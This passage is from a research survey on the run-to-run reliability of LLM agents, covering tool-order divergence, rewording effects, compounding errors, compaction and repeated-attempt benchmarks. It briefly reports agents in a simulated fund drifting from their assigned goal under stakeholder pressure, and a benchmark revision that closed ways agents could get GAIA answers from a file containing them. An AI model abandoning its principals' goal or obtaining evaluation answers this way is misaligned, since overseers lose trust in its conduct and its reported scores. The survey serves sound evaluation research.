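Changes in the order of tools were also associated with failure. Yagubyan grouped model-task combinations by how consistently the model used its tools. Runs in the more consistent group were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% in the less consistent group. Variation in arguments was not clearly related to success.

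Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. A run counted as wrong if it skipped a required tool, so some changes in the sequence were failures by definition. The argument measure counted "Alice" and "alice" as different even when the difference didn't affect the tool's result. In a real refund system, one wrong digit in an argument could be worse than an extra lookup.

The study also reports that 60% of first differences in tool calls occurred in the first two steps. This is not very surprising, because even the tasks classed as hard needed only about three tool calls on average.

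Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, used 200 questions that require combining facts from more than one passage. The agent could search for document titles, retrieve a document or give its final answer. Four models answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. The last column comes from a smaller test with 20 questions and five runs of each:

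| Model | Accuracy | Different action sequences in ten runs | Different action sequences in five runs at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In a small test at temperature zero, Claude and Gemini took the same actions in all five runs of every question. An agent's actions can therefore be repeatable on short tasks, even though temperature zero does not guarantee identical tokens. Whether their text was also identical was not recorded.

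By the second step, Llama's runs had diverged on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. These figures probably do not count every difference in a search query, because Mehta also reports that only 74% of pairs of Claude's runs agreed at step 2 on a subset of 100 questions. Claude's runs must therefore have disagreed on at least 26 questions, whereas 6% of all 200 questions is only 12. The two measures must define an action differently. Perhaps one includes the wording of queries and the other includes only the type of action.

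Early divergence is a weak sign of failure. Llama answered 71.7% of questions correctly when its runs diverged early and 85.8% when they diverged later, but harder questions may cause both early divergence and errors. When Mehta tried to predict correct answers from agreement at step 2, the four models' scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

The number of different action sequences over the whole run was more informative. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions with one or two sequences and 41% to 65% on those with four or more. This relationship weakened after accounting for how hard each question was, and it disappeared for Claude.

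### Different searches, different answers

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, three Adobe researchers, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), tested a deployed agent that answers questions about product documentation. They ran it ten times on each of 739 questions of the kinds real users ask. The agent found the correct page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. In a single run, it found the page 61.5% of the time on average.

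The researchers then compared the answers. Ten runs give 45 pairs per question, or 33,255 pairs in total, and a language model judged that 8,092 of them, about 24%, did not convey the same answer. For these pairs, the researchers looked for the first step where the two runs acted differently:

| First difference | Share of pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Number of searches in the first round | 20.1% |
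| Other differences in searching | 23.8% |
| Final answer only | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Extra steps in one run | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

In one example, a user asked about administrative and usage reporting. One run sent four searches at once, including one about audit logs, while another sent three that focused on administrative reports. The two runs therefore wrote their answers from different material.

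Gupta and colleagues conclude that planning the searches is the main cause of inconsistency. Their method can't establish this, because they excluded pairs with equivalent answers before looking for differences. If the number of searches differed just as often in those pairs, that difference would not explain why other pairs' answers differed. The shares also depend on fixed cutoffs for the similarity between two searches or passages of reasoning. About 10 of the 23.8 points in the second row come from pairs with no clear point of divergence, only accumulated small differences in search wording.

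Answers can differ even when the searches are effectively the same. Of the 1,454 pairs in which only the final answer differed, 185 contained contradictory factual claims. In one run, the agent told the user that production sandboxes, a type of separate workspace, cannot be reset, but in another it said they can be, with caution.

### Different actions, same result

Some tasks can be done in many ways with the same result. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 frontier model, on 50 tasks in ordinary desktop software. The model ran at a low reasoning setting and did each task five times. It got the same score in all five runs on 48 of the 50 tasks, although the number of steps often varied.

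In one task, the agent had to clean up a column of movie titles in a spreadsheet. Its five runs took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 steps, where a step is a group of mouse and keyboard actions sent together. In the longest run, which took 97 seconds, it entered formulas row by row and returned to the same menu more than once. In the shortest, which took 40 seconds, it selected the whole column, filled it with one formula and saved the file. The score depended only on the finished spreadsheet, and all five runs received full credit.

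The consistent scores also reflect how easy or hard these tasks were for the model. It completed 42 of them in all five runs and six in none, so a different series of actions came with a different result in only two tasks.

The same model was less consistent on harder tasks. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, includes 29 tasks that involve games. GPT-6 Astra solved 18 of them at least once in three attempts, but only 10 in all three. Even a strong model's success can therefore depend on how a particular run unfolds when a task is close to the limit of its ability.

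### Does rewording change the route more than reformatting?

In these studies, the runs began from the same request. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, changed the request and followed the effect through the agent's steps. They used five kinds of edit, in two groups:

- Rewording meant paraphrasing the question or replacing words with synonyms.
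- Changes of presentation meant rearranging the text, altering spacing and capital letters, or adding irrelevant material.

The researchers tested ten models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require several facts. Each model worked in two scaffolds, one for step-by-step reasoning and one for alternating between reasoning and actions. For each edit, the researchers recorded how often the final answer differed from the answer to the original question. Random variation between runs adds to the rates for both groups, so subtracting one rate from the other should largely cancel it.

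Among edits matched for how much text they changed, rewording changed the answer 19.7 percentage points more often than changes in presentation did. Rewording had the larger effect in 64 of 68 test combinations, some of which were repeats with edits written by a different model.

The size of the gap depends heavily on Qwen models. It was 11.1 points in the 48 combinations without them, which implies an average of about 40 points in the other 20. Qwen models also wrote and judged the edits in the main experiment. A paraphrase that accidentally changes a relationship in a mathematics problem should change the answer, and a weak judge could miss the error. Agreement between the first judge and a second from another model family was only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a sample of the second judge's decisions, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36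 combinations.

The paper's versions differ in how openly they present such limits. The abstract of an earlier version reports that several stress tests failed. A stricter statistical test did not confirm the proposed reasons the gap was larger in some combinations than in others. The combinations with the largest gaps also changed when a model from a different family wrote the edits. The earlier version also retracts two explanations of how the edits affect an agent because they did not hold up in a new model.

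The current version moves most of the failed tests to an appendix and does not mention the retractions. It also does not explain why one of its analyses finds a positive gap in only 14 of the 28 original combinations it covers, when the headline result allows at most four exceptions among all 68.

To see how the edits affected the agent's steps, Zhang and Guo analyzed 1,800 runs of Qwen2.5-14B, a model outside the original ten. After a rewording, the agent usually took the same first action. But from the second step, its written reasoning differed more from the original run's than it did after a change of presentation, by 0.06 to 0.09 on the similarity scale. Rewording also affected more of the later steps than changing the presentation did, but only by an average of 0.17 steps per run.

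The researchers call this pattern stealth divergence. We would expect it if reasoning can carry a difference forward while the first action stays the same. But it cannot explain the 19.7-point gap in answers, because Qwen2.5-14B had almost no gap. Its reasoning drifted measurably, but the drift rarely changed the final answer. The gap averaged 1.1 points in the combinations where the researchers had predicted a positive result and 0.4 points in the others.

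## Do the differences keep growing in long runs?

Differences between long runs can grow, stay the same or shrink, depending largely on whether anything in the run corrects mistakes. A model that reads its own earlier errors can make more of them, but a failed test or an exact reminder can correct a run within a step or two. Only a few experiments follow a model for hundreds of steps, and they usually record errors or final results rather than how much two runs differ.

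### A run that can recover

A simple model shows how much recovery matters. At each step, a run is either on a good course or off it. A run that is on course leaves it with probability $a$, and a run that is off course returns with probability $b$. If every run starts on course, the share still on course after $t$ steps is

$$p_t = \frac{b}{a+b} + \frac{a}{a+b}(1-a-b)^t$$

With $a = 0.02$, the formula gives:

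| Steps | No recovery (b = 0) | Some recovery (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.7% | 88.0% |
| 50 | 36.4% | 83.4% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 83.3% |
| 400 | 0.03% | 83.3% |

In the last column, runs keep making mistakes. At each step, about 1.7% of runs leave the course and just as many return, so the number off course stays level.

The model assumes that the two probabilities never change and depend only on the run's current state, and that all ways of being off course are alike. Each assumption can fail for real agents. An early mistake may make the next one more likely, and some mistakes are permanent. The model also doesn't measure how far apart two runs are. It treats two failed runs as the same, even if one agent refunded the wrong customer and the other closed the case without replying.

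### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the chance of a mistake rises as mistakes accumulate. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

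If a model had a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right, half of its attempts would contain a mistake by about turn 69. In the experiment, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. The researchers scored only whether the model had added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an old mistake carried forward did not count again. The drop could come from the longer context or from the model's earlier mistakes in that context. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no planted errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell, even in these large models.

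The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will also continue a pattern of wrong answers. In the two-state model, $a$ would rise with every mistake in the context.

Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. With reasoning on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards success at the task, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer to old answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

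In a separate test, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without self-correction, that would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per number.

Evidence from realistic agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and found similar behavior in roughly 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions that require tools). But an agent may repeat a bad search either because the first one is still in its context or because it has no better idea, and notes on a transcript don't show which.

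### A mistake that stays the same size

A mistake can also persist without causing others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a ledger for 400 steps with reasoning off. At each step, it copied a code, added two numbers, reported whether it had seen the code before and wrote down how many records it had processed. In 20 runs on each of two machines, the record count was never wrong.

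Serval then altered one line of the model's own output, about 100 steps in, so that the count was 10 too high. Some 16 to 20 steps later, the count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. The difference neither grew nor shrank, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of zero. This was reasonable, because the task required the model to carry its last count forward and nothing in the later messages contradicted that count. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

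A single reminder was less reliable. In another test, a block of irrelevant text before each message made the count go wrong in 15 of 20 runs. The model received one reminder of the correct count, just after its first error. The count then recovered and stayed right in four of the 15 runs, recovered but later went wrong again in four, recovered only briefly in one, and never recovered in five. In the remaining run, the error came too late to tell. With a reminder before every message, the count was right throughout all 20 runs.

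Other errors in the ledger task changed differently over time. On one machine, the model mistook a new code for an old one once in 3,860 cases before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 cases after it. By then, the context contained many more codes to confuse. Errors in copying codes and adding numbers stayed at roughly 0.4% to 0.5% of steps. A model can therefore become less reliable at one part of a task during a long run while staying about as reliable at another.

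### Inheriting another agent's drift

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the goal an agent was given. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied it in a simulated investment fund. The agent was told to maximize profit, but stakeholders sent messages urging it to favor the environment. The drift score ran from 0, when the agent held only stocks that served its assigned goal, to 1, when it held only stocks that served the environmental goal.

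GPT-4o mini, from 2024, drifted over 30 steps, while newer models from 2025 hardly did. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps:

- Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both without reasoning, continued to drift.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with reasoning, usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it fully.
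- GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 returned to it consistently.

Most models varied considerably between repeats. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions stated that the whole budget, including existing investments, had to serve the goal.

In a longer version, the goal changed partway through, and the newer models again took over from GPT-4o mini. They typically put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited, so the old difference remained in the portfolio as well as in the text.

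Recovery was much more common in a second setting, where the agent ranked emergency-room patients. Only Qwen3-235B remained noticeably off course after taking over a drifted history. The researchers suggest this is because ranking patients is simpler. It may also matter that patients leave the queue, while old decisions stay in a portfolio until the agent reverses them.

Thirty steps of another agent's behavior is a large change in context, so these experiments test whether an agent can recover from it, not whether a tiny difference grows. They also do not include the strongest models of late 2026.

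### Are failures in longer runs more random?

If random differences accumulated during a run, repeated attempts at a long task should fail in more varied ways than attempts at a short one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting a model's error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts. For a software test that the agent's code passes with probability $p$, the split is

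$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. The researchers' main measure, which they call error-incoherence, is the variance as a share of the total error. For three imaginary agents:

| Agent | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same half of the tests | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
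| Has an even chance on every test | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Has a 90% chance on every test | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The third agent is the most reliable of the three, but it has the highest variance share. Variance share describes how an agent's failures are distributed, not how often it fails.

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on exam questions, safety questions and software repair, at least 30 times per question. Across these tasks, the share of error due to variance rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Where no correct answer existed, they measured the variance itself, which also rose.

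Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To test this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts had a clearly higher variance share, although both halves had similar accuracy. But the researchers did not control the length of an attempt, and an agent might take more actions because it has already gone wrong.

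Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the variance share fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks with at most 5 million parameters learned to imitate a procedure for finding a minimum. Over 2,048 steps, the variance share rose in all of them, then leveled off in the smaller ones. This experiment measured variance between runs with different starting points, which is only loosely comparable to variance between repeated attempts at one task.

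Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it, but they did not test this explanation.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense, since even an almost perfect model can have a variance share close to 100%. RobertM also argues that the measure does not rise with model size in most of the experiments. In the discussion of that critique, members of the research team accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They described the effect of size as complex but defended the effect of length as extremely robust. RobertM also disputes the paper's conclusions about future AI, but mostly does not dispute the effect of length.

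*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* challenges the explanation of the length effect. For many questions, a long argument can plausibly support more of the answer options than a short one can. Long attempts would then vary more because of the questions, even if no random differences accumulated in the model's reasoning.

*The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines losing track of earlier information, failing to look for information and having the wrong values. The essay proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision to see which failures disappear. Serval's reminders successfully did something similar for a simple count.

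### When the context keeps a disturbance

How the scaffold builds the next context can affect whether a disturbance lasts. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted extra text partway through. A program converted the recent text into a vector at each step and grouped similar vectors into clusters.

Even with nothing inserted, two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Inserting 400 tokens that seemed to belong in the text raised the rate to about 67%, which is 32 percentage points above this noise floor.

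Many of these changes were temporary, and the rule for updating the context made a large difference:

| Rule for the next context | Effect of the inserted text |
|---|---|
| Add each output and keep the last 12,000 characters | With 400 tokens, 36% of loops left their starting cluster and were still outside it at the end |
| Add each output and keep everything | The same measure passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75% to 80% by 1,500 tokens |
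| Replace the context with the inserted text | Nearly every loop ended in a different cluster from its comparison run |
| Replace the context with the latest output, and show the inserted text only once | 12% to 32% ended in a different cluster from their comparison run |

With the first rule, the inserted text usually dropped out of the context before the end. Jaca and colleagues saw a similar effect when they limited how far back a small model's attention could reach. In the third row, the rule almost guarantees a high rate because it makes the inserted text the entire context.

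Runs also leave the starting cluster more easily than they settle in a particular new one. When the loop kept its full history, the share of runs that moved to a new cluster and were still in it at the end reached about 50% only at 1,500 tokens.

These loops had no tools and no task to complete, and the clusters describe the kind of text produced without measuring whether it is correct. Inserting 400 tokens is also a much larger change than altering one word. For agents, the useful comparison is between the update rules, because most scaffolds keep earlier outputs, which can let a disturbance last.

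### Conversations between models

Each participant in a conversation responds to the other, which could enlarge a difference or limit it. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Over ten rounds, changing only the layout of GPT-5.2's character description shifted its cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point.

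Ye and colleagues call this a butterfly effect and argue that small differences can compound through repeated interaction. A cooperation rate averaged over ten rounds cannot show whether they do, because the layout might have affected the first move as much as the last.

Conversations can also settle into recurring patterns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Debates by different models began similarly, then moved toward regions typical of each model. When Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three random seeds, each model returned to a similar region. The differences between models therefore grew, while differences between repeated runs of one model stayed limited.

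The main score for this separation is weak evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and Ko and Geiping interpret values above 1 as separation. But the score equals

$$1 + \frac{W_B}{W_A} + \frac{d^2}{W_A}$$

where $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the two models' spreads and $d$ is the distance between their centers. It is above 1 for any two models whose endpoints vary, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. The published scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of the eight are below 2. The plots of the endpoints and the repeated debates support the claim better.

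When two different models debated, they moved toward each other's regions by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved its partners strongly, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to move. Ko and Geiping also cite a more extreme case from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model, the copies went from discussing philosophy to thanking each other and then to exchanging symbols.

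Conversations can end in a similar style but lead to different decisions. They can also reach that style without a lasting drift in the model's internal state. For example, a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mainly on the latest user message.

### How feedback brings runs back together

An agent can receive corrections from outside the text it writes. Suppose a coding agent leaves out a bracket in one run and misspells a function name in another. When it runs the program in each case, an error message identifies the faulty line. After the agent fixes the errors, both programs may pass the same tests, even though the two contexts still contain different text.

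Similarly, rereading a file can correct an agent that misremembers a function. Two runs with different recollections then have the same correct version in their contexts. Passing the tests is also a signal that an agent can stop, so runs that took different routes can end with equivalent results.

In the two-state model, such checks give runs a chance to recover. Suppose that runs go off course with probability 0.02 per step and recover only through a check, which happens every ten steps. If the check corrects every off-course run, the share of runs on course falls to 82% before each check and returns to 100% after it. If the check corrects only half of them, the share eventually alternates between about 69% and 85%.

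Outside correction may help explain why coding runs can diverge within the first 1% of their text and still solve many of the same tasks. Serval's experiment provides more direct evidence of it, but only for a simple count. None of the studies described here removes the feedback from a realistic agent's environment to test whether its runs then end farther apart.

Feedback can also reinforce a mistake. In Menon and colleagues' investment simulation, an agent that had started to drift received messages praising its new direction.

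### Direct measurements over hundreds of steps

Some of the longest runs come from simulated businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, an agent operated a vending machine over roughly two thousand messages. Even the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well in some runs and failed badly in others. Failures typically began when the agent misjudged its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it hadn't. The agent then got distracted by side issues or abandoned the job. Filling the context window did not seem to cause the failures directly, since the models usually stalled well after it was full.

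This resembles a run that goes wrong and does not recover, but final balances do not show when two runs diverged or whether their behavior kept diverging. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards. If one run earns \$20 a day and another \$18, the gap between their balances grows from \$2 after one day to \$730 after a year, even though their behavior differs by the same amount every day.

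The environment also adds variation. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a language model writes the suppliers' replies in Vending-Bench, so two agents that behave identically can still receive different messages. The paper also describes newer simulations with reproducible suppliers or rule-based clients. Repeated runs in those simulations could isolate the variation that comes from the agent.

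Long runs often involve compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier context. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine and says that agent systems often do it well before the context is full. In principle, a summary could make two runs more alike by removing differences in wording, or create a lasting difference by omitting something important.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured such omissions in long agent tasks. Of three rules that the agent had to follow, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The loss slowed down, perhaps because some rules are easier to preserve than others. If every compaction had removed a third of the remaining rules, fewer than 2% would have survived all ten, instead of about a third. No compaction method consistently did better than the agent's ordinary summary of its own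 context, even when the agent could consult the full earlier text in a file.

A summary can also add misleading information. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most include instructions to list decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent cannot tell whether an item in the summary is a plan the summarizing model invented or a fact the environment established.

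*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) measured the immediate effect of context compression on an agent's behavior. At a fixed point in a run, the researchers sampled 24 next actions with a summary in the context, 24 with a shortened history and 24 with the full history. Compressing recent events weakened their influence on the agent's choice of next action. The researchers did not carry out the sampled actions, so the experiment cannot show whether the difference would have grown or disappeared.

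Better summaries may help an agent stay on course. *CompactionRL* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air both to do the task and to write summaries. The trained summaries became longer and more detailed, and the agent spent less effort re-exploring the same material after compaction.

A single summary's effect on the result of a run is hard to trace because, as *RECAP* (2026) points out, it depends on many later actions and sometimes on further compactions. None of the experiments described here starts pairs of realistic agents from the same state and measures the distance between them at each step over hundreds of steps, with or without compaction.

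## How far apart do outcomes end up, and how much of that is chance?

In late 2026, one of the strongest models both passed and failed about a quarter of a set of everyday tasks across three identical attempts at each. Its average score hardly changed because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Researchers need to know the noise floor, meaning how much results vary between identical runs, to judge whether a reworded prompt or a different agent has changed the results.

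### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton published a set of reliability metrics in February 2026 and later revised it. In the final version, they tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

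Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the outcome consistency for that task is

$$C = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

The score is 1 if every attempt ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. An earlier formula gave every mixed result a negative score, which the software then set to zero. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, explains the correction:

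| Successes in five attempts | Earlier score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The corrected score is still somewhat too high when there are few attempts. An agent with an even chance of passing each task should score 0, but with five attempts per task it would score 0.2 on average, because four or five of the results will often match by luck.

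To measure robustness to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and compared the accuracy $A$ on the two versions:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{A_{\text{reworded}}}{A_{\text{original}}},\ 1\right)$$

In Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model has an accuracy of 60.3%, an outcome consistency of 0.795 and a prompt robustness of 0.872. That robustness implies that accuracy fell to about 52.6% on paraphrased prompts. If the model ran each paraphrase once, the difference would have a standard error of roughly 3 points from chance alone, so the 7.7-point drop is probably a real effect of the wording.

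Smaller drops are harder to interpret because the formula counts losses but not gains. With the same amount of random variation, a model unaffected by the paraphrases would score about 0.98 on average.

Prompt robustness ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across the 15 agents. Most agents scored close to 1 when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data.

### Similar actions in a different order

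Rabanser and colleagues also report that agents choose similar types of action from run to run but vary the order, a pattern they call "what but not when". The score for types compares the proportions of each action type in two runs. It is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for runs with no action types in common. The score for order is the similarity score, based on edits and length, that Yagubyan also used for the order of tools. Across the 15 agents on the results page, the average score is 0.84 for types and 0.70 for order.

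Suppose one run of the refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy and pays, while another reads the policy before looking up the order. Both runs take each type of action in the same proportion, so the score for types is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, so the score for order is 0.33.

With these formulas, the score for order can never be higher than the score for types. Any difference in the mix of actions requires edits to the sequence, and reordering the same actions requires edits without changing the mix. The formulas therefore guaranteed the direction of the result, and only the size of the gap is informative.

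The gap between the two scores also reflects how many times each action occurs, not only the order. If one run searches and reads one page, and another searches and reads two, they score 0.98 for types and 0.67 for order, even though both search before reading. Comparing only runs that contain the same actions the same number of times would isolate the effect of order.

### Has reliability improved more slowly than accuracy?

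The revised paper concludes that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model development, while accuracy rose substantially. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The revision also closed three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including access to a file that contained them.

The two quantities are on different scales, so comparing the slopes of two lines on a chart can mislead. These are the results for the least and most accurate of the 15 agents:

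| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Reliability had less room to rise because it started at 0.69. The more accurate agent's failure rate is 76% lower, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is 52% lower. By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw numbers.

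The overall score averages the last three rows. Most of its rise comes from predictability, which measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Consistency, which concerns repeated runs, is only 0.05 higher.

Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy. If an agent fails nearly every task, its outcomes can't vary much. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the lowest value, 0.55, belongs to an agent with an accuracy of 50.3%. As models improve from very low accuracy, their measured consistency can therefore fall before it rises.

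The intraclass correlation, which Mustahsan and colleagues used to evaluate agents in December 2025, takes accuracy into account. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks instead of differences between repeated attempts at the same task:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The intraclass correlation is 1 for an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks, because the task fully determines the outcome, and 0 for an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task.

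For GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks, a single outcome has a variance of $0.603 \times 0.397 = 0.239$. The variance within tasks is $(1 - 0.795)/4 = 0.051$, or 0.064 after correcting for having only five attempts. The intraclass correlation is therefore about $1 - 0.064/0.239 = 0.73$.

The same calculation gives about 0.55 for the least accurate agent in the table and 0.71 for the most accurate. Both estimates are rough because the leaderboard combines two benchmarks. But if the most accurate agents are also the newest, repeatability has probably improved more than the nearly flat consistency score suggests.

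The intraclass correlation needs to appear alongside the success rate because, like the variance share that Hägele and colleagues used, it does not measure how often an agent fails. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a correlation of 0. Adding some trivial and some impossible tasks to a benchmark would raise the correlation without any change in the agent.

### Repeated attempts at everyday tasks

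The Princeton study only covers models up to mid-2026. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has more recent results from agents tested on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. In November, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reported 53,100 attempts by 12 models. The December revision has 84,600 attempts by 19 models, in up to five scaffolds and at three levels of reasoning effort. Each combination of model, scaffold and effort level had three attempts at each task.

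Overall, 42.9% of attempts passed. In 59.9% of cases, agents passed at least one of three attempts, and in 26.5% they passed all three (pass^3). The table compares six models, averaged over scaffolds and effort levels. The third column of numbers shows what pass^3 would be if the model had the same chance of passing every task, and the last shows how often the other two attempts pass when one does.

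| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass^3 with equal chances | Other two pass if one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24.4% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 23.7% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 10.4% | 63% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 4.4% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 19.9% | 7.6% | 0.8% | 38% |

All six models solve some tasks far more reliably than others. For the strongest models, one success is fairly good evidence that the agent can repeat it. GPT-6 Astra passed at least once in 75.1% of cases and every time in 48.8%, so its results were mixed in 26.3%. This corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.63.

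Some of the variation may come from the grading. Another language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and an attempt passed only if it met every criterion, typically seven or eight. The judge agreed with human annotators on 89.9% of the individual criteria in a sample. Koc notes that the judge graded each attempt only once, so inconsistency in its grading adds to the variation in the agent's results.

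Under this rule, if the judge wrongly failed just 2% of satisfied criteria at random, a perfect answer to a task with eight criteria would fail 15% of the time, and three perfect answers would all pass only 62% of the time. Errors that the judge repeated on every attempt would lower the score without making the agent look inconsistent.

How far apart outcomes end up also depends on what counts as an outcome. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right place in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed only because the note did not name the files that supported the choice. These agents would seem very consistent to a user who only wanted a place to eat, but not to one who needed to check the reasoning.

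### Repeated single questions

Models sometimes get easy questions wrong, even when the task involves no tools or long series of steps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 simple questions about text and images, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into families of four closely related prompts.

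The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly. They could solve every family of questions at least once, but were consistently right on only 85.8% of families on average. The weakest of the 12 models in the paper's main comparison was consistently right on 18.6%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon.

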